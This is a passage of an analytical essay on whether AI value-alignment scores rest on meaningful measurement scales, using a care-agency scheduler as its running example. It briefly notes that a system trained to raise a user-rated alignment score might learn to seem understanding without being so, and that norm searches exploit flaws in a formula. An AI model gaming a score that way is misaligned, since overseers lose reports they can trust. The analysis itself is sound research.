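| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive | Order, and ratios of differences | Temperature in Celsius |
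| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* positive | Order, ratios of differences, and ratios of the numbers | Length |

For example, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. But a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C on either scale. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal.

Under this classification, a conclusion drawn from the numbers is meaningful only if it still holds after every permitted change to them. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarises Stevens's principle as using only those statistics that stay the same when we move between equally legitimate sets of numbers. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, apply the same idea to conclusions in general.

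Their example shows how an average can fail the test. Suppose three patients in one town rate the importance of privacy 1, 4 and 5, and three in another town rate it 2, 3 and 6. The averages are 3.33 and 3.67, so the second town seems to care more. If only the order of the ratings has meaning, we can replace 3 with 2.1, 4 with 5, 5 with 6, and 6 with 6.1, because the order stays the same. The averages become 4 and 3.4, and now the first town seems to care more. The median passes the test because it is higher in the first town both times.

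### What a ranking settles

Suppose a patient ranks privacy (*v*₁) above continuity of care (*v*₂), and continuity above punctuality (*v*₃). Under option X, a new carer comes late but works without opening her record, which promotes only privacy. Under option Y, her regular carer comes on time but brings a trainee who reads the record, which promotes continuity and punctuality. An agent could add up the weights of the values that each option promotes:

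| Weights of *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | X |
| 3, 2.5, 2 | 3 | 4.5 | Y |

All three sets of weights fit her ranking, so the ranking alone can't determine the choice. A programmer could easily arrive at the weights in the first row by numbering the ranks from the bottom. The norm-selection formula of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, which makes each value outweigh all the lower ones combined, gives the weights in the second row.

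The ranking does settle other choices. Under option Z, a new carer comes on time and works without the record, which promotes privacy and punctuality. Z scores higher than Y under every set of positive weights that preserves the ranking. Punctuality adds the same amount to both totals, so the only difference is that Z promotes privacy and Y promotes continuity, and she ranks privacy higher.

A program can check any pair of options by counting how many values each option promotes among the top one, the top two and all three.

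| Option | Of the top value | Of the top two | Of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One option beats another under all such weights if it is never behind in these counts and is ahead at least once. This works because an option's total equals

(*w*₁ − *w*₂) × first count + (*w*₂ − *w*₃) × second count + *w*₃ × third count

and all that the ranking guarantees is that the three multipliers are positive. X is ahead of Y in the first count but behind in the last, so the choice between them depends on the sizes of the multipliers.

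Three values can form eight sets, which gives 28 pairs of sets, and X against Y is the only pair whose order the ranking doesn't determine. With four values, there are 10 such pairs out of 120. An agent can therefore often act on a ranking without inventing weights, and ask the person about the rest. However, this assumes that an option either promotes a value or doesn't. If X protects privacy slightly and Y greatly improves continuity, the agent also needs to measure both effects on a common scale.

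Even an interval scale of importance can't settle the choice between X, which promotes a value with weight 3, and Y, which promotes two values with weights 2 and 1. The sums are tied, but an interval scale permits adding 1 to every weight, and Y then wins by 5 to 4 because it gets the extra point twice. Weights in a sum therefore need a fixed zero, as on a ratio scale.

### How designers treat the numbers

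Averaging the ratings in Schwartz's surveys assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, but the labels don't show that the step from 6 to 7 is the same size as the step from 0 to 1. Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, nobody should average ordinal ratings, but he saw a "pragmatic sanction" for doing so because it is often fruitful. The averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal.

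This defence seems adequate for research on groups, where researchers can check whether the scores predict anything. It is weaker for an agent that acts on one patient's scores. A designer could recalculate the agent's choice with the upper steps of the scale stretched or compressed, and trust the choice only if it stays the same.

Centring the ratings causes a worse problem if someone then uses the results as weights. Suppose a patient rates privacy 7, continuity 5 and punctuality 3. Subtracting her average of 5 leaves 2, 0 and −2. An agent that multiplied its scores by these weights would try to make her carers late, although she rated punctuality as important. Centred scores can show which values she puts first, but zero now represents her average rating instead of no importance.

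Zero also has a fixed meaning, indifference, on the scale from −1 to 1 that Osman and d’Inverno use. Suppose a designer converts Schwartz's ratings to this scale by matching the two ends with the formula (*x* − 3)/4. This turns 3, "important", into indifference, and 0, "not important", into −0.75, which is strong opposition. Dividing by 7 instead keeps zero at zero, but it turns −1, the survey's only rating for opposition, into a mild −0.14. The survey doesn't record how strongly someone opposes a value, so no formula can recover that strength.

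Osman and d'Inverno also suggest that people could supply a partial order of their values, which may be more intuitive, and that a program could convert it into numbers. Suppose a patient ranks both privacy and continuity above punctuality, but doesn't compare the first two. Any numbers will either rank one of those two above the other or make them equal, and she said neither. A program can avoid this by considering every set of weights that fits her ranking. It would find that promoting privacy and continuity is better than promoting privacy and punctuality, but it would leave open whether privacy matters more than continuity.

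The averages in their taxonomy need at least an interval scale too, whereas the maximum or the minimum would need only an order.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a person's value system as a ranking of options, but represent it by weights that add up to 1. They then use the Bradley–Terry model to convert the difference between two options' scores into a probability of preference. If one option scores one point higher, the probability that it is preferred is about 73%. They evaluate the result only by which option it favours, which requires only a ranking. The weights are harder to interpret, because other weights may reproduce the same choices.

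### When trade-offs yield a cardinal scale

People can provide more than a ranking if an agent asks them about trade-offs. The relevant theory is additive conjoint measurement, which the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960 and Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed independently in 1964. It starts from comparisons between options that differ in two respects, such as how late a carer arrives and how many new people read the patient's record. Luce and Suppes give conditions under which such comparisons yield a score for each respect, so that the option with the higher total is always the one the person prefers. In plain words:

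- **Complete and consistent comparisons:** She can compare any two visits, with ties allowed. If she likes one visit at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- **Independence:** If she prefers a 10-minute delay to a 20-minute one when nobody new reads her record, she also prefers it when two people do.
- **Cancellation (the Thomsen condition):** Her trade-offs fit together, in a way that the example below illustrates.
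- **No infinite differences (the Archimedean condition):** Enough small steps eventually add up to more than any larger one. Someone who would accept any delay at all to keep one stranger from reading her record fails this condition.
- **Fine enough steps:** The agent can match a change in one respect with a change in the other.

If all of these conditions hold, the scores form an interval scale. The agent can choose one unit for both respects and a separate zero for each.

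A trade-off scale measures changes in how well a situation serves a value, not the importance of the value by itself. It is therefore meaningful to say "One new reader is as bad for her as the first 20 minutes of lateness", which compares two changes, but not "Privacy is as important to her as punctuality".

### How an agent could test the conditions

Independence is the easiest condition to test because the test needs only simple choices. A patient's preferences violate it if she wants her regular carer to come as early as possible but would rather a stranger came later, when her daughter is there. No weighted sum of lateness and unfamiliar carers can represent these preferences.

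To test cancellation, the agent has to find pairs of visits that the patient considers equally good, which it can do by adjusting the delay until she has no preference. Suppose it finds that

1. 30 minutes late with two new readers is as good as 40 minutes late with one, and
2. 40 minutes late with none is as good as 10 minutes late with two.

The 40 minutes and the two readers both appear once on each side, so they cancel. If her preferences are additive, she must also be indifferent between 30 minutes late with no new readers and 10 minutes late with one. If she clearly prefers one of these, no additive scale fits her answers.

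If she passes, the agent can use one new reader as a unit for measuring lateness. Suppose she finds an on-time visit with one new reader as bad as a visit 20 minutes late with none. The agent then asks what delay with no new readers would be as bad as a 20-minute delay with one. If she says 40 minutes, the second 20 minutes count as much as the first. If she says 30, the ten minutes from 20 to 30 count as much as the first 20, so scoring lateness in minutes would misrepresent her preferences.

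With three or more values, the cancellation condition follows from a stronger form of independence. The agent then needs only ordinary choices, such as which of two visits she prefers, rather than exact indifference.

Real answers will be noisier than this. A patient may not care about a difference of five minutes, so she is indifferent between 0 and 5, 5 and 10, and so on up to 30, but not between 0 and 30. This violates the first condition, though it isn't unreasonable. Luce and Suppes describe a model called a semiorder, which allows for it by predicting a preference only when two scores differ by more than a fixed threshold. They also describe a method by Jean-Claude Falmagne that treats each matching delay as a random quantity and uses the median of repeated answers. An agent should therefore not reject the scale because of one contradictory answer, but it needs to ask more questions.

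An agent can ask only a limited number of questions, so more than one scale may fit the answers. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when a finite set of levels has only one additive scale, apart from the choice of unit and zeros. If several scales fit, the agent should check whether they all lead to the same recommended visit before asking the patient another question.

Gambles provide another way to get an interval scale. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theory, a person whose choices between gambles meet certain conditions acts as if maximising the average of utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The agent could ask what guaranteed delay is as bad as an even chance of no delay or an hour's delay. But psychologists' experiments have cast doubt on these conditions, and many patients would probably find questions about carers easier to answer than questions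 about lotteries.

### Why rankings of answers can't identify the best model

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always select the model the developer most prefers.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one considers the first prompt more important and so prefers model 1, while the other considers the second more important and prefers model 2. Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm that receives nothing else must select the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

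This is much like the choice between X and Y, with prompts in place of values. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another makes small improvements on two others. Counting wins favours the second model. If the medical correction is worth 100 and the small improvements 0.2 each, the first model is far better.

The theorem matters only where developers have to make trade-offs. If one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it. But trade-offs seem common. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples during ordinary training on comparisons, performance on 27% of them ended up worse than at the start.

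The Bradley–Terry model derives strength of preference from how often people choose one answer over another, but that frequency doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, although the stakes are very different. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so the frequency can't be observed.

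Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected over 25,000 of these judgments, which labelers said took roughly 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. The scores share a unit but have a separate zero for each prompt, much like the scores from trade-offs between lateness and new readers.

In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could judge which model they preferred overall. Training on the payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons alone. Comparisons alone therefore often do well enough, though they can't guarantee the right choice.

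The results from full training were more mixed. The model trained on payments gave the preferred answer about as often as the other model (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better when the answers people would pay more for were given more weight (56.7% against 52.8%), and worse on questions of style (55.6% against 66.7%). If the payments measure importance, the method should make this trade-off.

Stated payments may not measure exactly how important a value is to someone. Labelers said what they would pay but didn't spend any money, and the proof that payments identify the best model assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person. Money also seems a poor measure for some values, since a patient who refuses to name a price for her privacy may care about it a great deal.

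Even without exact identification, a rule that uses only comparisons may come reasonably close to the best result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes research on "distortion", which measures how much welfare such a rule can lose. Researchers have proved that when each annotator makes only one comparison, no rule can bring the worst-case distortion below a certain limit.

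### Values that a person cannot compare

All these methods assume that people can compare any two options. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may be incomplete, because some values may be incommensurable, but their definition of a value system still requires a complete ranking. A single number for each option has the same limitation, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater than the other.

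A patient who can't choose between living alone and having a carer in the house day and night may consider them equally good, or she may be unable to compare them. An agent can distinguish these cases by slightly improving one option, for example by offering a live-in carer she likes better. If she considered the options equally good, she should now choose the carer. If she welcomes the improvement but still can't choose, she didn't consider them equally good. If the improvement is too small for her to notice, the agent may wrongly conclude that she can't compare the options.

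Equal scores would be misleading in the second case. An agent that treats the options as tied may choose her home at random, or because it is one euro cheaper. With a partial order or a range of weights, the agent could instead represent that it doesn't know which option to choose. It can still discard any option that is worse under every weight in the range, then ask her about the rest.

She might not have an answer, and the agent would then need another way to decide, such as keeping her present arrangement until she makes up her mind. That policy may be sensible, but it comes from the agency and not from her values.

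### Comparing one person with another

Suppose the agency has a reliable cardinal scale for each patient. Moving a carer's visit would raise one patient's score by 2 and lower another's by 3, so the total would fall by 1. But the unit of each patient's scale is arbitrary. If the agency halves every number on the second patient's scale, the numbers describe her preferences just as well, but the same move would raise the total by 0.5.

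Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, list which rules for combining people's satisfaction remain available under different assumptions about what we can compare. They require that a rule

- works for any combination of preferences,
- ranks two options without regard to other options,
- respects unanimous preferences, and
- treats everyone alike.

| What the agency can compare between patients | Rules that remain |
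|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Who is better off, but not by how much | Maximise the lowest or the highest satisfaction |
| The sizes of gains and losses, but not who is better off | Maximise the sum |
| Who is better off, and the sizes of gains and losses | Maximise the lowest, the highest or the sum |
| Ratios of satisfaction as well | The same rules, and sums of powers or logarithms |

The first row is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies when there are at least three options. It holds even when each person has a cardinal scale, if nobody can compare the scales, though people often describe it as a problem with rankings. Asking patients better questions about their own trade-offs therefore doesn't solve the problem.

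Berdoz and Wattenhofer have people report satisfaction within fixed limits, but point out that this doesn't make the numbers comparable between people. Similarly, two patients who both give privacy a 0.9 on the scale from −1 to 1 may care about it to very different degrees. The same doubt applies when a community combines its members' importances into a single taxonomy.

Payments have a common unit, but a dollar usually matters less to a rich patient than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, which gives everyone's payments the same spread. This is reasonable for labelers who all judge answers for one developer, but among patients it would give someone who is mildly annoyed by everything as much influence as someone who is desperate.

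The agency could still adopt such a convention, but should then defend it as a decision about fairness, since no measurement of the patients can justify it. It can avoid some comparisons between patients by letting each one control who reads their own record. But when two patients want the same carer at nine o'clock, they can't each control her schedule, so the agency still needs a rule for deciding between them.

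## Can these representations support a measure of alignment?

An alignment score is a number meant to say how well behaviour satisfies a value system. Osman and d’Inverno calculate one from their value taxonomies. They multiply the importance of each property node, I(*p*), by the degree to which behaviour satisfies it, sd(*p*). They then add the products and divide by the number of property nodes:

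alignment = (sum over all properties *p* of I(*p*) × sd(*p*)) / number of properties

In one example, a uHelp community encourages people to volunteer and has rules for spreading tasks evenly. Property p1, the balance between asking for and offering help, has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5. Property p3, the even division of tasks, has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

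(The printed formula for p1 favours the wrong members, but the problems below would remain if someone corrected it. The example's importances also differ from the 0.8 and 0.7 in the single mothers' taxonomy, which would give 0.515.)

### What is 0.475 out of?

The highest possible score in this example is 0.75 rather than 1, because a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would get (1 + 0.5) / 2. Dividing by the total importance, 1.5, instead of the number of properties would raise the maximum to 1 and give the community in the example 0.633.

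It is also unclear how many properties to count. The community's taxonomy still contains p2, with an importance of 0, so the divisor should be 3 and the score 0.317. The example divides by 2, as if the taxonomy no longer contained p2, although removing it is optional and only tidies the diagram. Keeping p2 therefore lowers the score by a third.

The divisor doesn't affect comparisons of two behaviours under one taxonomy, because it is the same for both, but it does affect comparisons between communities. Suppose the volunteers who help older people care only about p3 (importance 0.9) and satisfy it to a degree of 0.6.

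| Divide by | Community in the example | Volunteers helping older people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of relevant properties | 0.475 | 0.540 |
| Number of all properties | 0.317 | 0.180 |
| Total importance | 0.633 | 0.600 |

The volunteers are ahead only in the first row. Total importance is probably the best of these divisors, since dividing by it gives the share of what each community wants that the community gets. It needs adjusting if some importances are negative, because the total could then be zero.

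### A different maximum can reverse the order

Comparisons under one taxonomy also have a problem. Suppose the community considers new rules that would raise p1's satisfaction to 0.8 but lower p3's to 0.2. The score would be (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45, so the present rules seem slightly better.

This result depends on max R, the highest ratio of requests to offers that the designer allows for in the formula for p1. Osman and d'Inverno say the maximum depends on the domain and should be chosen for each scenario. Because the formula divides positive satisfactions by max R − 1, lowering the maximum from 6 to 5 multiplies them by 5/4.

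| Maximum ratio | Score under present rules | Score under new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475 | (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45 |
| 5 | (0.625 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.5375 | (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55 |

The new rules now rank higher, although nobody has asked for or offered any more help than before. The ranking changes when the maximum is about 5.3, and a community is unlikely to have a firm opinion on whether the maximum should be 5 or 6.

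Reducing the importance of p1 from 1 to 0.8 would exactly cancel the effect of the lower maximum. The statement that p1 is twice as important as p3 is therefore incomplete without the maximum, just as the scheduler's weights were incomplete without units. A designer could address this by asking members how much moving from the bottom to the top of p1's range would matter to them, compared with moving from the bottom to the top of p3's. Members can answer this question about trade-offs only if they know what the top and bottom of each range are.

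Changing the maximum also rescales only the positive satisfaction values. If a community's satisfaction is −0.5 one year and 0.5 the next with a maximum of 6, its average is 0. Lowering the maximum to 5 raises that average to about 0.06.

The satisfaction of property p3 depends on similar choices. For the volunteers with 6, 3 and 3 tasks, it is about 0.41 under one measure of unevenness and about −0.12 under the other.

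### Credit for avoiding what one detests

Osman and d'Inverno's discussion of the score assumes that satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, but their formulas for p1 and p3 give numbers from −1 to 1. Switching between the two ranges can change whether a score is positive, though not which of two behaviours scores higher under one taxonomy. With the importances in the example, satisfactions of −0.5 and −0.9 give a score of −0.475. Rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the same satisfactions become 0.25 and 0.05 and give a score of about 0.14. Since a negative score is supposed to indicate misalignment, the community would be misaligned on the range from −1 to 1 and slightly aligned on the range from 0 to 1.

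The range matters even more for values that people oppose. Suppose the community detests members paying each other for favours, gives this an importance of −1, and nobody ever pays. This property adds nothing to the total if the satisfaction scale starts at 0, but if the scale starts at −1, it adds (−1) × (−1) = 1, as much as a fully satisfied property of the highest importance. The score in the example would then rise from 0.475 to (0.95 + 1) / 3 = 0.65.

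People may deserve some credit for avoiding what they think is wrong. But under this rule a community could improve its score just by listing more things it detests and never does.

### What each representation allows

A degree of alignment is the most demanding kind of measure. Most of the representations in earlier sections support something simpler.

| What the program stores | What it can measure | Example from the care agency |
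|---|---|---|
| Names of values, or links between them in an ontology | Nothing about alignment by itself | "Privacy" is a kind of self-direction |
| A condition or norm | Satisfied or not, and how often | On 97 visits out of 100, no new reader opened a record without consent |
| A ranking of options for one value | Better or worse for that value | Waiting protects privacy better than sending the substitute |
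| A ranking of values, and which of them each option promotes | Better or worse, but only for some pairs of options | Promoting privacy and punctuality beats promoting continuity and punctuality |
| Two rankings of the same options | Distance between the rankings | The scheduler and the patient disagree about 3 pairs of visits out of 20 |
| Importances, with satisfactions scaled to chosen limits | A degree that depends on those limits | A score of 0.475 |
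| Scores derived from one person's consistent trade-offs | A degree, in a unit the agency chooses | The change is worth as much to her as 20 minutes less delay |

A simpler measure is often enough. Serramia and colleagues can find the most value-aligned set of norms using only rankings, because choosing the best set doesn't require knowing how good it is.

Distances between rankings also avoid the problem of units. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* defines "discordance" as the share of pairs of behaviours that two rankings order differently. In one test, simulated drivers cared to different degrees about safety, comfort and reaching their destination. The learned value systems agreed with the drivers' preferences on about 91% of pairs. For comfort alone, however, the program ordered only about 75% of pairs correctly, so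 good overall agreement can hide a badly learned value. The percentage also depends on which pairs are in the test, and a program will do well if most of them compare a careful driver with a reckless one.

Researchers often go further than their data allow. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call alignment a quantitative measure, although people's comparisons directly support only an order.

Rakshit and colleagues use a distance with a similar problem in their study of whether language models' replies match the models' stated values. They code a model's stance on each of ten values as 1 (support), 0 (neutral or absent) or −1 (opposition), add up the differences between the stated and expressed stances, and divide by 20. A reply that opposes one value the model had endorsed gets a distance of 2/20 = 0.1, and so does a reply that leaves two endorsed values unmentioned, though most people would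 probably consider the first reply worse. The study's main measure, an F1 score, avoids this problem by treating the three stances as separate categories, but it ignores their order, so it doesn't count opposition as a bigger mistake than silence.

Some scores rate norms instead of behaviour. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) rates each step from one state of the world to another on a scale of −1 to 1, by how much someone prefers the new state with respect to a value. A norm's score is the average over all the steps that can occur when it is in force. *Measuring Value Alignment* applies the idea to a car. A norm of always driving slowly scores 0 for safety, because the car starts safe and stays safe, while a norm of driving fast when it is safe scores about −0.22. That order is sensible, but the score measures changes in safety rather than how safe the car is, so a norm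 that kept a wrecked car wrecked would also score 0.

### Asking users whether a system seems aligned

Another approach is to ask the people who use a system. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire of 13 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. Eight are about value understanding, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes". The other five are about value manifestation, or whether the system's actions and their results reflect what the user cares about. One of these is that the system "led me away from what I wanted". The overall score is the average of the two parts.

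The researchers started with 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires and cut them to 274. Seven experts rated how relevant these were, which left 106. About 600 people then rated the remaining statements after watching or reading about one of six AI systems, including a medical robot that enforced health goals against its user's will. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people answer similarly, suggested the two parts, manifestation and understanding, and data from another 259 people supported them. Their reliability was 0.91 and 0.89 respectively, where 1 is perfect.

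The scores relate to other measures roughly as one would expect. The two parts correlated at 0.64 and 0.60 with trust in the system and at −0.54 and −0.45 with finding it creepy. They had little relation to how much people like technology in general. In a further test with 658 people, some saw a self-driving car turn left carefully and others saw one take a risk. The careful car scored 0.81 standard deviations higher on manifestation and 0.24 higher on understanding. Others read about a travel agent that planned a budget trip to London, or one that ignored the budget and chose London, Ontario. The agent that kept to the budget scored 0.96 standard deviations higher on manifestation and 0.45 higher on understanding.

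This is much more validation than any other measure in this section has, but it doesn't establish whether the questionnaire measures values or competence. Someone can book a hotel in the wrong country by mistake, whatever their values. A better test would compare a competent system that pursues the wrong aims with an incompetent one that pursues the right aims. The split into two parts may come partly from the wording, because all the manifestation statements are negative and all the understanding statements are positive. The risky car is some evidence against this explanation, since it affected manifestation scores much more than understanding scores.

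Hegemann and colleagues say people should use the scores only for comparisons, because there are no data yet on what a normal score is. They also warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn to seem understanding without being so. The care agency would face a simpler problem, which is that a patient's rating wouldn't change if the scheduler showed her record to five strangers and she never found out. The agency's logs would record the breach but not that she felt rushed, so the agency would need both logs and ratings.

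### How often researchers assume that values are measurable

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on AI value alignment. They found that 90% of the papers treat values as measurable, while 79% neither define nor describe values. Preferences stand in for values in 82%, usually as judgments about which of two answers is better. Only 9% base values on principles, and 91% don't specify whose values they refer to.

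This is partly because of how the sample was chosen. Smart and colleagues began with four highly cited papers on learning from human preferences or feedback and collected 576 later papers that cite them. Starting with the most cited, they kept those that were really about value alignment. Papers chosen this way are likely to use preferences. Research on norms and value taxonomies belongs to a different literature, so it probably makes up little of the sample.

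Some of the classifications are also uncertain. At least two of the researchers read each paper, and they agreed 89% of the time on whether it treats values as measurable and 75% of the time on whether it defines them. After allowing for chance, agreement was 0.54 and 0.22, where 1 is perfect. The audit counts values as measurable if one can quantify them with negligible loss of precision. Many researchers who train models on preferences might deny that values can be quantified this precisely, even though their methods seem to rely on a similar assumption.

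I expect the main finding to hold despite these problems because the percentages are so high. But "measurable or immeasurable" is too coarse a choice. Ranking values and counting broken norms are both forms of measurement, and people can do either without assuming that fairness comes in units. The missing definitions are a more serious problem, because nobody can check a measure if its designers haven't described what it measures.

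### A good scale, a good grounding and good data

An alignment score can fail for three separate reasons, and fixing one does nothing about the others.

The numbers may not form a meaningful scale. If they don't, a new maximum can reverse the order of two sets of rules. The remedy is to obtain the numbers from people's trade-offs, or to draw only conclusions that don't depend on arbitrary choices.

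The grounding may be invalid, in which case the program measures something other than the value, and a better scale would not fix this. For example, a program might measure the loss of privacy by counting the people who newly read a patient's record. That count is on a ratio scale, but it stays the same if one of those people gossips about what she read.

Sierra and colleagues show how much the grounding can matter. They simulated two players who repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and compared three tax rules by how well each fit one player's idea of equality. In one setting, that player always cooperated and the other acted at random.

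| What the player prefers | Best-aligned rule | Worst-aligned rule |
|---|---|---|
| More equal total gains | Tax that takes more from larger gains | No tax and a flat tax (tied) |
| More equal gains, if the player's own gain is not lower | All tied | All tied |
| A higher gain for the player, regardless of equality | No tax | Tax that takes more from larger gains |

The last preference is hardly a kind of equality, which makes the complete reversal less alarming, but the program would still label all three results "alignment with equality". Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, explicitly leave the meaning of each value to the system's designer. This makes clear who is responsible, but someone else still has to check the designer's choice. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, researchers often don't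 set out the mathematics behind the functions they use for how far a norm promotes a value, which makes checking harder.

Finally, the inputs may be unreliable. Annotators often disagree about which values a comment expresses, and the importances people state are probably no more consistent. In the uHelp example, reducing the importance of p3 from 0.5 to 0.4 puts the new rules ahead, by 0.44 to 0.43. Records of behaviour can also be incomplete, because the app does not count help that neighbours offer each other in person.

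Reliable inputs don't make a measure valid. The questionnaire's statements form two consistent groups, but people's answers could be consistent because they are judging competence. Similarly, a program that counts new readers will produce the same figure every time without detecting the gossip.

### Is a rough score better than none?

There is a reasonable case for using imperfect scores, because the alternative is often a vague impression that people can't check. Osman and d'Inverno think taxonomies help people deliberate about values and their importance, and a score adds to this by showing what people's choices imply. A community that sees its new rules score below its old ones may realise that it gave p3 too much importance. *Measuring Value Alignment* argues that scores let people compare norms and examine the trade-offs between values such as safety and efficiency, though it acknowledges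 that nobody has yet tested its method empirically. Montes and Sierra also calculate, for example, how well norms designed for one value serve another, so that designers can reconsider their choices.

I find this convincing for comparisons that hold when the arbitrary numbers change. Suppose a third set of rules gives satisfactions of 0.5 for p1 and 0.2 for p3. The present rules do as well on p1 and better on p3, and the new rules do better on p1 and as well on p3, so the third set scores lower than both, whatever positive importances and whatever maximum the community picks. The ranking of the present and new rules does depend on these numbers, which usefully shows that the community has to decide how much it cares about each property. A program could run this check and report "too close to call" instead of 0.475 against 0.45.

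The case is weaker when the score is used as a target. Montes and Sierra use a program to search for the norms with the highest alignment, and such a search will exploit any difference between the formula and the value it is meant to represent. With p1 as printed, a program testing thousands of norms would favour those that discourage people from offering help, whereas a person comparing two proposals would probably notice that something was wrong.

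A score can also lead people to end a debate too early. The care agency's board may move on to the next item after hearing that alignment rose from 0.45 to 0.475. If it instead hears that visits are more punctual but more strangers are reading records, somebody will probably ask whether the patients wanted that.
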